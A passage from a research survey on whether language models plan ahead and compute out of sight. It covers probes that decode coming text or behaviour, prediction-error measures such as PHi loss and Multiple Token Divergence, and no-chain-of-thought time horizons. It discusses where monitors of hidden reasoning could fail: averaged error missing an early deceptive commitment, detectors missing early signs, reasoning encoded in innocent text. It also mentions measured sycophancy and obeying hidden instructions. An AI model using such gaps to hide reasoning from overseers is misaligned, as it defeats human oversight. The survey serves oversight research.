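The model doesn't need the sine of 10 · x_n at position n but may need it at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine in its first layer as the number arrives, then add up ten of them in its second. If it doesn't compute them in advance, it has to compute all ten at once. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the normal model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes also detected the sine of the current number in the normal model's state after the first layer, before it was useful.

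Transformers can learn to compute ahead, but small ones seem to do little of it on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch, both normally and with myopic training, which removes any incentive to prepare for later text. The next-token loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read other positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the reduction in loss that the normal model got from seeing earlier text.

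However, the passages were only 64 tokens long, so the model had few later tokens to prepare for. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size. That comparison is less well controlled, because the Pythia models had already been trained normally before the myopic training began. Today's leading models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about them.

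Because pre-caching by definition doesn't help with the next token, a predictor scored only on the current output probabilities can miss it without penalty.

### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to decode whole paragraphs. They took text written by Llama 3.2 3B and recorded the states at the paragraph break, a single token, in every layer. They then tried to reconstruct the paragraph that followed in two ways:

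- They copied the states into a fresh run of the model that contained nothing but a paragraph break, and let it write.
- They trained a linear map from the states to a vector of 1,024 numbers that SONAR, a separate program, can turn back into text.

For comparison, they also had the model generate the paragraph from a blank context and from the first few tokens of the real one. A paragraph regenerated from the full preceding text scored 0.82 for similarity to the original. The linear map scored 0.55, five real tokens 0.50, the copied states 0.43 and a blank context 0.20. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the states contain as much information about the coming text as five or more of its tokens.

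The linear map produced a paragraph in the same general domain or closer 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the copied states. But its paragraph matched in moderate detail only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the copied states and 17% for five real tokens.

Five tokens' worth is a modest result, because the opening of a paragraph often names its subject, and a decoder given only the topic of the whole document would also beat a blank context. To partly address this, a further experiment prompted Gemma 2 9B for one paragraph on a topic and a second on an unrelated topic. The average similarity between the decoded text and the second paragraph was 0.12 for states before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 just after it. The states at the break therefore contain information about the next paragraph in particular. But the prompt had already given the second topic, so the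 model may only have retrieved it from there.

Decoding an outline of the whole document from the state at the end of the prompt worked less well. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately 54% of the time, and matched at least minimal details 24% of the time. The prompts included a title and a list of topics, so matching the subject is little evidence of a plan. Pochinkov and colleagues call the outline results relatively weak and say the model forms plans "just-in-time". They see only weak evidence that a model this small plans explicitly, by representing an intended result and steering towards it. There is better evidence that its states reflect where the text is likely to go next.

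### Forecasting answers and behaviour

A response's conclusion is often easier to predict than its wording. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation and then choose an answer. They trained linear probes to predict that answer from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote anything. A probe gave a forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold, set so that at least 90% of forecasts would match the model's own answer. Otherwise the model wrote its explanation as usual.

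Across 27 classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. Similar probes predicted whether the model would refuse a request. On a mixture of malicious and harmless prompts, they made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. The probes performed somewhat worse on longer outputs and could not predict whether an answer would be wrong.

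Many of these tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, are easy enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. The explanation then contributes little to the answer, which matters to anyone who monitors written reasoning. But a probe could also succeed just by classifying the prompt. A model will probably refuse to help with a crime, and a careful reader could predict that from the request alone.

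In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's own states help predict its final answer, beyond what can be predicted from its text. Llama 3.2 3B answered ten mathematics questions step by step. At each token of a response, the researchers sampled many alternative continuations to estimate how likely the model was to reach each final answer. They trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from Llama's state at that token, and a second probe to predict them from the states of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, when given the same text.

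The average KL divergence was 0.11 for Llama's states and 0.19 for Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always naming the most common answer. So most of what the probes could predict was available to another model reading the text, and Llama's own states added a little more. Even that difference is uncertain, because Gemma is the smaller model and the training and test tokens seem to come from the same responses, where neighbouring tokens have nearly the same distribution of outcomes.

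### Before the model commits

Forecasts also have a limit that no predictor can overcome, because the outcome may depend on tokens that the software has not drawn yet.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models each prompt ten times and measured how often their behaviour varied. The six tests covered behaviours such as complying with harmful requests, flattering the user and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Depending on the model and the test, behaviour varied on 23% to 88% of prompts.

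Kortukov and colleagues cut each response after every sentence and sampled ten continuations from that point. They then trained a linear probe on a middle-layer state to predict the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. In 64% to 91% of cases, the probe correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Some of the errors must come from the training targets, since ten samples give only a rough estimate of a probability. In one pair of responses, they attribute a drop from 70% to 40% in the chance of complying to a small difference in the opening words. With ten samples each, that is a difference of only three samples, which could easily be chance.

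They then trained the same kind of probe only on states from finished answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. Overseers might naturally build a detector this way, by collecting examples of bad behaviour and training on the model's states. These probes predicted future behaviour much worse than the first ones. The gap was smaller in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent behaviour they are likely to show separately from behaviour already in the text. The probes may also have done worse because states in the middle of reasoning differ in many other ways from the final-answer states they were trained on. Either way, a detector trained on completed misbehaviour may miss its early signs.

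The forecasts were good enough to steer a model's behavior. Software sampled several candidates for each sentence and kept the one whose forecast most favored the desired behavior. A distilled 8-billion-parameter model complied with 70% of the requests in the refusal test without steering, 29% when steered toward refusal, and 90% when steered toward compliance.

Zur and colleagues connected open outcomes with a different kind of steering, adding a vector to the model's states. In one question, about the profit or loss on a book, the correct answer was a 3% profit. Adding the vector could steer Llama towards that answer until the model wrote the word "loss". After that, the likely outcome changed to a 3% loss, and steering almost stopped working. Across the tokens of the response, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the correct answer's original probability. They take this to mean that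 a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. The correlation shows only that steering towards an answer works better when the model was already fairly likely to give it. The detailed analysis also covers only a handful of questions.

### Planned rhymes

The clearest case of a plan comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's activity into features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

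They then altered the plan. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green" to a poem about moonlight, the second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. Steering at other tokens in the couplet had no effect.

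The earlier words changed along with the last one, which distinguishes a plan from a forecast. Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test. The Anthropic researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

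Open models have mostly shown weaker planning. Hanna and Ameisen first tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Of the models whose features they examined, only the largest reliably chose "an" correctly, and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. On rhyming couplets, even that model seldom planned far ahead. Near the end of the second line, it usually retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line.

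Ma and Rui tested this directly on larger models by replacing the state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, then checking which rhyme the model used. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the other rhyme, although this estimate rests on five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none switched. A linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in all three models, but Qwen and Llama relied on the state at the last word of the first line instead.

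Other work on open models also finds that the rhyme can be steered in advance, but seldom at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports such steering across many models, and according to Ma and Rui, it mostly works at the last word of the first line. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) initially reported that two small models shared Claude's planning site, the line break. According to a July 2026 correction, steering worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and had no effect at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain which models plan at the line break, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B.

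### When a plan should be hard to predict

A plan makes later text easier to predict for anyone who can read it. Let Y be the rest of the line, X what the predictor already sees, and P the plan. If H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section, then

H(Y | X, P) = H(Y | X) − I(Y; P | X)

The last term is the information that the plan adds about the rest of the line, and it can't be negative. Suppose a predictor given only the first line assigns equal probability to eight rhymes. Its uncertainty about the final word is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the model's state at the line break encodes a plan to end on "rabbit" and the predictor can decode it, the uncertainty falls to zero. The words leading up to "rabbit" also become easier to predict.

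So if planning causes a spike in prediction error, the spike should come when the plan forms, not while the model carries it out. In Gemma 3 27B, that would be at the line break, around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect there to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which bring information about the rhyme from the end of the first line. A predictor can read this information from the line-break state from layer 31 on, but not at layer 20.

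Where the spike appears also depends on the predictor's input. If the input includes only the current position, it leaves out a plan stored at the line break. When the model is about to write "rabbit", attention retrieves the plan, and the predictor's error may jump then, as it did for the seller's name in the contract. An experimenter who looked only at the error would conclude that the model was reasoning about which word to write, when it had selected the word a line earlier.

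A spike in error at the line break would also be hard to interpret. Three of Gemma's heads put 95% to 99% of their attention on the rhyme word, so much of the computation there is a lookup, and a lookup alone can raise the error.

Some commitments may not produce a spike in prediction error. In the book example, the model's course changed when the software happened to draw the word "loss". A predictor could have reproduced the probabilities at that token perfectly without knowing which word would be drawn. In the responses that Kortukov and colleagues studied, the likely behaviour often changed over several sentences, so any error from forming the plan might be spread over hundreds of tokens.

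Because of this timing, a monitor that averages prediction error over a whole response could miss a brief spike at the start. If a model settled on a deceptive answer early and then wrote towards it, most of the response might be more predictable than an honest one worked out along the way. The rhyme studies did not measure prediction error, but Gemma 3 27B would be a good model to test this on, because its weights are public and Ma and Rui have already located the position and layers to check.

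## Prediction error as a measure of how much a model is computing

Vincent Herrmann, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their co-authors proposed prediction error as a general measure of how much a model is computing, and tested whether it rises on tasks that demand more computation. Their experiments provide the most direct evidence for the hypothesis so far, though that evidence is much stronger for small models trained on artificial tasks than for large language models.

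In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) measured how well a model can predict its own future hidden states. They used this instead of next-token loss, which can't measure how much a model is computing. The loss is very high on a string of random tokens, even though no computation would help the model guess the next one. In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, they describe the aim as detecting when a model is "thinking hard".

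### The PHi layer

PHi stands for "prediction of hidden states". A PHi layer goes partway up the stack, and everything that the lower layers send to the upper ones has to pass through it. At position t it works like this:

1. The lower layers compute the hidden state h_t as usual.
2. An encoder converts h_t into a probability distribution over a latent code, a vector of numbers that should keep only the useful part of the state. For each number, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation.
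3. The software draws a code z_t at random from that distribution.
4. A decoder converts z_t back into an approximate hidden state, and the upper layers use this approximation to predict the next token.
5. Separately, a small transformer called the prior gives its own distribution for the code at position t. Its only input is the codes from earlier positions, z_1 to z_(t−1).

The PHi loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

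PHi loss at t = KL( encoder's distribution ‖ prior's distribution )

Take a single number in the code, and suppose the prior gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder gives the same values, the loss is zero. If the encoder gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is

log(1 / 0.5) + (0.5² + 2²) / 2 − 1/2 ≈ 2.3 nats

A real code has hundreds or thousands of these numbers.

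The prior uses what the lower layers passed up at earlier positions to estimate what they have just computed at the current one. A tuned lens instead estimates what the remaining layers will do at the same position. The prior also doesn't receive the newest token, so its error includes any useful information the token brings, even if the lower layers hardly had to process it.

Training minimises the sum of the next-token loss and the PHi loss, and information that the prior can't predict raises the PHi loss. The encoder therefore learns to include such information only if it reduces the next-token loss on later tokens by more than it raises the PHi loss. On random text, nothing the encoder could store would improve later predictions, so it leaves the tokens out and the code stays predictable.

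This is how the method deals with a weakness of ordinary prediction error. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe the "noisy TV" problem: a program rewarded for finding things it can't predict will keep watching a screen of static. They favour measures of how much a system learns from something, but point out that these can be calculated only after the system has done the computation. That is a serious drawback for a program choosing what to study next, but it matters less to an overseer watching a model that is already running.

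### Learning an unfamiliar language

For their first experiments, Herrmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch, with a PHi layer after layer 6. Much of its training text came from probabilistic finite automata. Each automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a token. To write a sequence, a program starts at a random state, follows a random outgoing arrow, writes its token, and repeats from the new state.

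The model trained on a mixture of four tasks:

- Memorised sequences, made of chunks from a small fixed set.
- Memorised automata, where one of ten fixed automata produced the text.
- Unfamiliar automata, where a new automaton produced each text and the model had to infer its structure from 10 to 20 examples.
- Random tokens.

Only the unfamiliar automata require the model to infer much as it reads. Next-token loss was low for both memorised tasks, highest for random tokens and in between for unfamiliar automata, so it doesn't single them out. PHi loss was clearly higher for unfamiliar automata than for the other three. An LSTM, an older kind of network without attention, showed the same pattern. This is relevant to hidden reasoning because the model never writes down the automaton it has inferred.

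Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether PHi loss rises with the complexity of the automaton. They measured complexity as the number of bits needed to describe it:

complexity = bits to specify which tokens it uses + m × (2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

where n is the number of states, m the number of arrows and v the number of tokens. Each arrow needs a starting state, an end state and a label. An automaton with 4 states, 4 arrows and 4 tokens takes 4 × 6 = 24 bits for its arrows, and one with 8 states, 16 arrows and 8 tokens takes 16 × 9 = 144.

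Complex automata also tend to produce less predictable text, so the researchers controlled for next-token loss. Across 1,000 unfamiliar automata, the remaining correlation between PHi loss and complexity was 0.37. If both followed a bell curve, then of two automata with the same next-token loss, the one with the higher PHi loss would be more complex about 62% of the time.

That relationship is real, but the complexity score measures how much information a model has to acquire and store, not the number of inference steps. A long list of unrelated facts also takes many bits to describe, and storing it requires no reasoning.

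### The PHi layer in a pretrained model

Herrmann and colleagues then inserted a PHi layer into Llama 3.2 3B and trained only that layer. They made 14 versions, each with the PHi layer after a different even-numbered layer from 2 to 28. When the PHi layer was placed early, its bottleneck blocked information the model needed, so next-token loss rose sharply while PHi loss was very low. After layers 18 to 24, the bottleneck did little harm, and PHi loss was higher for unfamiliar fiction and private computer code than for shuffled words, common software licences and simple tasks such as writing the numbers from 1 to 50 in Spanish.

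This is weaker evidence than the automaton experiments. The researchers focused on layers 18 to 24 partly because the kinds of text differed most there, which makes the separation look better than it would at layers chosen in advance. The test set had only five simple tasks, three licences and the openings of ten books. Fiction also differs from a software licence in many ways besides how much computation it requires.

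A larger test used MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5, each with a worked solution. Llama processed the solutions, and the researchers compared its average PHi loss with the difficulty level, again controlling for next-token loss. The correlation was 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.09), so it is almost certainly real, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, the problem with the higher PHi loss would be the harder of two about 52.5% of the time. The test also measures how much Llama computes while processing someone else's solution, which may be quite different from how much it computes while solving the problem.

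### Random text that appears twice

PHi loss fails most clearly on copying. Herrmann and colleagues added a fifth task to the training mixture, in which every chunk of random tokens appears twice. The model can predict the second copy almost perfectly by looking up the first. But to do so it has to send the chunk's contents through the bottleneck, and the prior can't predict those contents because they are random.

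In the transformer, PHi loss was much lower on copied text than on unfamiliar automata, but copied text still formed a distinct cluster with low next-token loss and fairly high PHi loss. The LSTM showed no such cluster, probably because LSTMs are poor at copying. The researchers note that an equal mix of new and repeated text makes the problem largest, and that a higher proportion of either would reduce it.

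The failure follows from the training objective, which filters out noise only when the noise has no later use. A long reference number that the model will have to quote is both random and useful, so the objective doesn't filter it out. The seller's name in the contract would be a smaller example, and an assistant that handles documents constantly has to carry such details forward.

Ordinary shifts in a text can also raise the error, so a jump in hidden states may mean only that the sentence has changed direction. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) describes a predictor that needs no training. It fits a straight line through the hidden states of the three preceding words, extends the line by one step, and measures the distance to the actual state at the current word. If the three states are a, b and c, the predicted state is (−2a + b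 + 4c) / 3. This distance helps predict how much effort people need to process the word, beyond what the word's improbability explains.

### Output heads that predict extra tokens

The PHi layer also adds noise that can make the model worse, its training can be unstable, and the results depend heavily on where the layer is placed. The group's next measure avoids most of these problems by using multi-token prediction heads, which some models already have.

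*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024) trained models to predict several future tokens at once, using shared main layers and a separate output head for each of the next n tokens. The paper found that this helps models learn more from the same amount of text. The extra heads can also draft tokens for speculative decoding, and some open models, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, now include them.

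A head can learn either from the actual text or from the main model's own probabilities. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) argues for the second approach, which minimises the KL divergence between the main model and the head. Calculating that divergence directly takes a lot of memory, but the paper shows how to get exactly the same training signal from quantities that ordinary training already computes. The signal also reaches the shared layers, so it may make the main model easier for the head to predict. The divergence would then depend on how developers trained the model as well as on the task.

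### Multiple Token Divergence

Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, turned the gap between the main model and such a head into a measure of computation. Suppose the model has just received the token x_t. The full model runs all its layers and gives a distribution for the token after it. The head takes the full model's last-layer state from the previous position, combines it with the raw vector for x_t, and runs a single transformer block. Then

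divergence at t = KL( full model's distribution ‖ head's distribution )

The head has the finished results of the computation at earlier positions and lacks only the full stack's processing of the newest token. If the divergence is small, one block was enough to replace that processing.

The head needs the newest token because otherwise the divergence mixes what the token reveals with what the model computes from it. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on two kinds of sequence, one made of uniformly random tokens and the other repeating one particular token. One bit of information is enough to tell them apart. But when the model detects that a sequence is repetitive, its output changes from equal probabilities for every token to near certainty about one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the divergence between those two outputs is log₂ 32,000, or about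 15 bits. PHi loss would be low, since the latent code has to change by only one bit. If the head receives the newest token, it can make the switch itself and the divergence mostly disappears.

The 15 bits are a worst case in which the head still gives every token the same probability. If both kinds of sequence were equally common and the head had learned this, it would give the repeated token a probability of about one half, for a divergence of only about 1 bit. The problem is still serious in practice. When the researchers repeated the experiments with small transformers, heads that did not receive the newest token diverged strongly on memorised automata as well as unfamiliar ones, although identifying one of ten known automata takes only about 3.3 bits.

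Heads that received the newest token separated the tasks more clearly than any other method tested. Their divergence was high for unfamiliar automata and low for memorised sequences, memorised automata, random tokens and copied text. The copying failure therefore disappeared in this test, presumably because a single attention block can look up an earlier token. After controlling for next-token loss, the correlation between divergence and the automaton's complexity was 0.524, but it was negative for heads that did not receive the newest token. Giving the newest token to the PHi layer's prior did not help separate the tasks.

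For large models, the researchers used MiMo-7B with its built-in head. On the worked solutions in MATH, average divergence had a correlation of 0.179 with difficulty, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. After controlling for next-token loss, the correlation was 0.162, compared with 0.079 for PHi with the same control.

Next-token loss had a stronger correlation with difficulty, but in the opposite direction, at −0.249. On average, MiMo predicted the text of hard solutions more easily. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues infer that the reasoning in hard solutions is no less plausible under the model but requires more of its capacity. Divergence and next-token loss also moved in opposite directions on solutions that MiMo wrote itself, even though they are positively correlated overall. Divergence therefore carries information that next-token loss does not.

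To check that the results didn't depend on MiMo, the researchers trained heads of one, two and three blocks for Mistral 7B, which took 9 to 11 hours each on a consumer graphics card. A larger head reduced the average divergence from 0.553 to 0.429 but hardly changed its correlation with difficulty. That correlation was about 0.1 for the worked solutions and only 0.04 to 0.05 for solutions that Mistral wrote. It is encouraging that head size made little difference to the correlation, but three blocks is still a small head, and the researchers acknowledge that a powerful enough one would bring the divergence to zero. They also warn that a simple pattern can cause divergence if it exceeds the head's capacity.

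Most of MiMo's divergence doesn't seem to have come with better prediction of the actual text. In the paper's comparison, its full output had a next-token loss of 1.345 and its head 1.425, a difference of only 0.08, while the average divergence was 0.469. On text drawn from the model's own distribution, the difference in loss would equal the divergence on average. For Mistral's one-block head, the difference in loss was 0.355 and the divergence 0.553, a much closer match.

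### Where a smaller model falls short

The low-compute predictor can also be a separate, smaller model. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) took correct responses written by Qwen2.5-72B and gave the text before each token to 15 models that differed from Qwen2.5-72B in size or training. For each token, they recorded the smallest model whose top prediction matched it. On two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters matched 92% to 95% of tokens.

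The few tokens the predictor missed tended to be hard for unrelated models too. Across three model families, the rankings of hard positions had partial correlations of 0.32 to 0.48, controlling for position and for how improbable each token was. This suggests that high error partly reflects something about the text, beyond the quirks of one predictor, but it doesn't establish that the hard tokens need reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter model also sampled its responses with some randomness, so some tokens may have been hard to match only because an unlikely word happened to be drawn.

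Du and colleagues then let the smallest model write part of the response before the large one took over again. Writing one token had no measurable effect on accuracy, but writing 64 lowered it by 9.4 percentage points. When the small model wrote the whole response, accuracy fell by 54 points. If the small model misses 5% to 8% of tokens, nearly every stretch of 64 should contain a miss. Most misses must therefore do no lasting harm, while a small number ruin the solution, but an average over the response gives both kinds the same weight.

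*Fail Fast, Win Big* (2025) attributes the failures of small draft models to passages that involve complex planning, multi-step reasoning or knowledge retrieval. Knowledge retrieval may take only a single lookup.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, looked for planning directly. As a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote solutions to mathematics problems, they measured how much its probabilities disagreed with those of Qwen3-8B, a larger model trained to reason. Most of the disagreement fell on a few tokens, typically about 5% of the way into the response. Words that a simple classifier labelled as planning made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of the tokens in the top 1% for disagreement. Replacing the smaller model's choice with the larger model's at about 8% of tokens closed much of the gap in accuracy between them.

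This is weaker support than it sounds for the idea that hard-to-predict tokens are where planning happens. Planning words were even more common (15.8%) among the tokens where the small model was most uncertain than among those where the two models disagreed most. Measuring that uncertainty doesn't require a second model. Part of the overlap between disagreement and uncertainty is also arithmetic, because Shen and colleagues measured disagreement as cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the small model's own entropy. And the planning they found appears openly in the text, in words used to announce a strategy.

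### Whether correct solutions have more or less error

If prediction error measured good reasoning, correct solutions should differ from wrong ones in the same direction whatever the method. They don't.

Herrmann and colleagues tested PHi loss on pairs of solutions that Llama 3.2 3B wrote to the same GSM8K problem, one correct and one wrong. The solution with the higher PHi loss was correct significantly more than half the time, and the one with the lower next-token loss was correct 71% of the time. The researchers suggest that a good solution is both coherent, which lowers next-token loss, and interesting, which raises PHi loss.

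Results on the MATH problems were similar, except that next-token loss was nearly useless, at about 52%. In pairs where the wrong solution had the lower next-token loss, higher PHi loss was strongly associated with being correct on hard problems but not on easy ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that hard problems often have a tempting solution that is too simple, and that avoiding it takes effort.

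Multiple Token Divergence gave the opposite result. With pairs of solutions that MiMo wrote to MATH problems, choosing the one with lower divergence was right 67.1% of the time. Choosing the one with lower next-token loss did better, at 73.3%. When both measures favoured the same solution, it was correct 80.4% of the time. Together these figures imply that the two measures agreed on about two-thirds of the pairs, and that next-token loss was right in about 59% of the rest. Divergence therefore adds some information but is the weaker guide of the two. GSM8K and Mistral gave the same direction, with smaller effects for Mistral. (One figure caption in the paper has correct solutions with higher divergence, but the text and the abstract of *Multiple Token Divergence* both associate correct reasoning with lower divergence, as do all the pair results.)

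Like PHi loss, the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens whose predictions settle in late layers, tends to be higher for correct answers. The disagreement that Shen and colleagues measured tends to be higher for wrong answers, as divergence does. They averaged it over the 100 tokens where it was highest, and this average predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.773 on MATH problems and 0.851 on GSM8K. The small model's uncertainty alone scored 0.718 and 0.817. Response length may account for part of both results, because wrong responses are often longer and a longer response has more tokens from which to take the highest 100.

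| Measure | Model that wrote the solutions | How researchers compared solutions | Level in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHi loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Pairs for the same problem | Higher |
| Multiple Token Divergence | MiMo-7B, Mistral 7B | Pairs for the same problem | Lower |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Mostly GPT-OSS | Five bins across problems | Mostly higher |
| Disagreement with a larger model | Qwen3-0.6B | Ranking across problems | Lower |
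| Next-token loss | Llama 3.2 3B, MiMo-7B, Mistral 7B | Pairs for the same problem | Lower |

The sizes of these effects aren't comparable, and the five-bin correlations are especially fragile. Chen and colleagues also tested average log probability and negative perplexity, which is a rescaled version of the same quantity. Both measures rank responses in the same order, so they should sort them into the same bins. Yet the average correlation with accuracy was 0.527 for log probability and 0.219 for negative perplexity. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning on the 2025 AIME problems, the change of scale reversed the sign of the correlation, from 0.616 to −0.677.

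In discussing the conflict between their two measures, Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues suggest that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it. If Llama's mistakes come mostly from taking shortcuts, its correct solutions will involve more computation than its wrong ones, whereas MiMo's will involve less if its mistakes come mostly from tangled reasoning.

This could be right, but they haven't tested it, and it would fit almost any result unless someone measured each model's tendency separately. The experiments also changed the model and the measure together. PHi loss includes useful information from the newest token, so a solution full of specific numbers and distinct steps may score higher than a vague or repetitive one. Divergence compares output probabilities, and may rise when the model is uncertain and the head can't reproduce that uncertainty.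 The two measures might therefore disagree even on a single model. Computing both for the same solutions from Llama and MiMo would show which explanation is better.

The results show that prediction error does not simply measure good reasoning. An overseer who treated high error as a sign of careful thought would be right about Llama's solutions under one measure and wrong about MiMo's under the other. Error more plausibly tracks the amount of computation, since both PHi loss and divergence rise with difficulty, but even that relationship is weak in large models. More computation can come from solving a hard problem, from confusion, or from taking a needlessly complicated route to an easy answer.

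Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues also tried changing the amount of computation. Their method, Divergence Steering, shifts the full model's probabilities either away from the head's or towards them. Shifting away favours tokens that are likely under the full model but not under the head. Of four artificial tasks that reward original answers, two benefited from steering away from the head and two from steering towards it. In creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged MiMo's stories and gave the best overall scores to those written with a slight shift away from the head. A shift towards it made the prose less overwrought. In preliminary tests on reasoning, steering brought no clear improvement, perhaps because it interfered with behaviour that the models had learned in later training.

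## How much reasoning models can do without writing it down

Detecting hidden reasoning matters only if models can do a useful amount of it. The most direct test is to stop a model from writing anything before its answer and see how hard a question it can still answer correctly.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related tasks such as reading messages hidden in text. Prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from writing out any reasoning.

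The researchers measured each question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with measured times. For others, they ran small trials, and they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. The second was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts.

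They then fitted a curve to each model's results. It is equivalent to

success rate at time t = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^a)

where t is the human time, a sets how steeply success falls, and H is the time horizon, the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. If H is 3 minutes and a is 0.5, the model gets 67% of 45-second questions right, 50% of 3-minute questions and 33% of 12-minute questions. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in three minutes.

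GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, had a horizon of about 3 minutes (95% interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes), or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The horizon doubled every 373 days across models (interval 167 to 691), and every 246 to 387 days in individual subject areas. Earlier research found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks for agents allowed to reason in text. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, which helps overseers who read it.

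The models may have memorised the answers. The researchers reply that some of the benchmarks do test recall but many need reasoning, so the headline figure tracks reasoning well but imperfectly. That seems fair, but human solve time is also a flawed measure of reasoning because a person reads a long document one line at a time, while a transformer processes all of it in parallel. Critics of the study pointed out that only one of its short-answer benchmarks had questions that take people more than half an hour. The task in that benchmark is to judge whether a record of an AI agent's actions shows sabotage, and people presumably spend much of their time reading the record. The researchers answered that the solve times are uncertain enough that other questions could also take more than half an hour, and that leaving out any one benchmark hardly changed the doubling time.

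Ward and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on what models could do out of sight, because reasoning models aren't used to answering immediately and a model might learn to encode reasoning in innocent-looking text. The figures don't show that any model is hiding its reasoning. The researchers think three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to make complex long-term plans to gain power.

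### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to the top of the scale. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026), by members of the same team, reports its results on 37 of the benchmarks. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Without written reasoning, it solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 39%, and 55% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, up from 1%. Its accuracy on Sudoku rose only from 25% to 31%.

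Astra failed so few of the longer tasks that there were few failures to fit the curve to. On the short-answer benchmarks, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but it was so flat that it predicted only 80% success on one-minute tasks. The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, which is consistent with the 30-minute estimate that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based on mathematics alone. Before Astra, they had forecast about 7 minutes by 2028.

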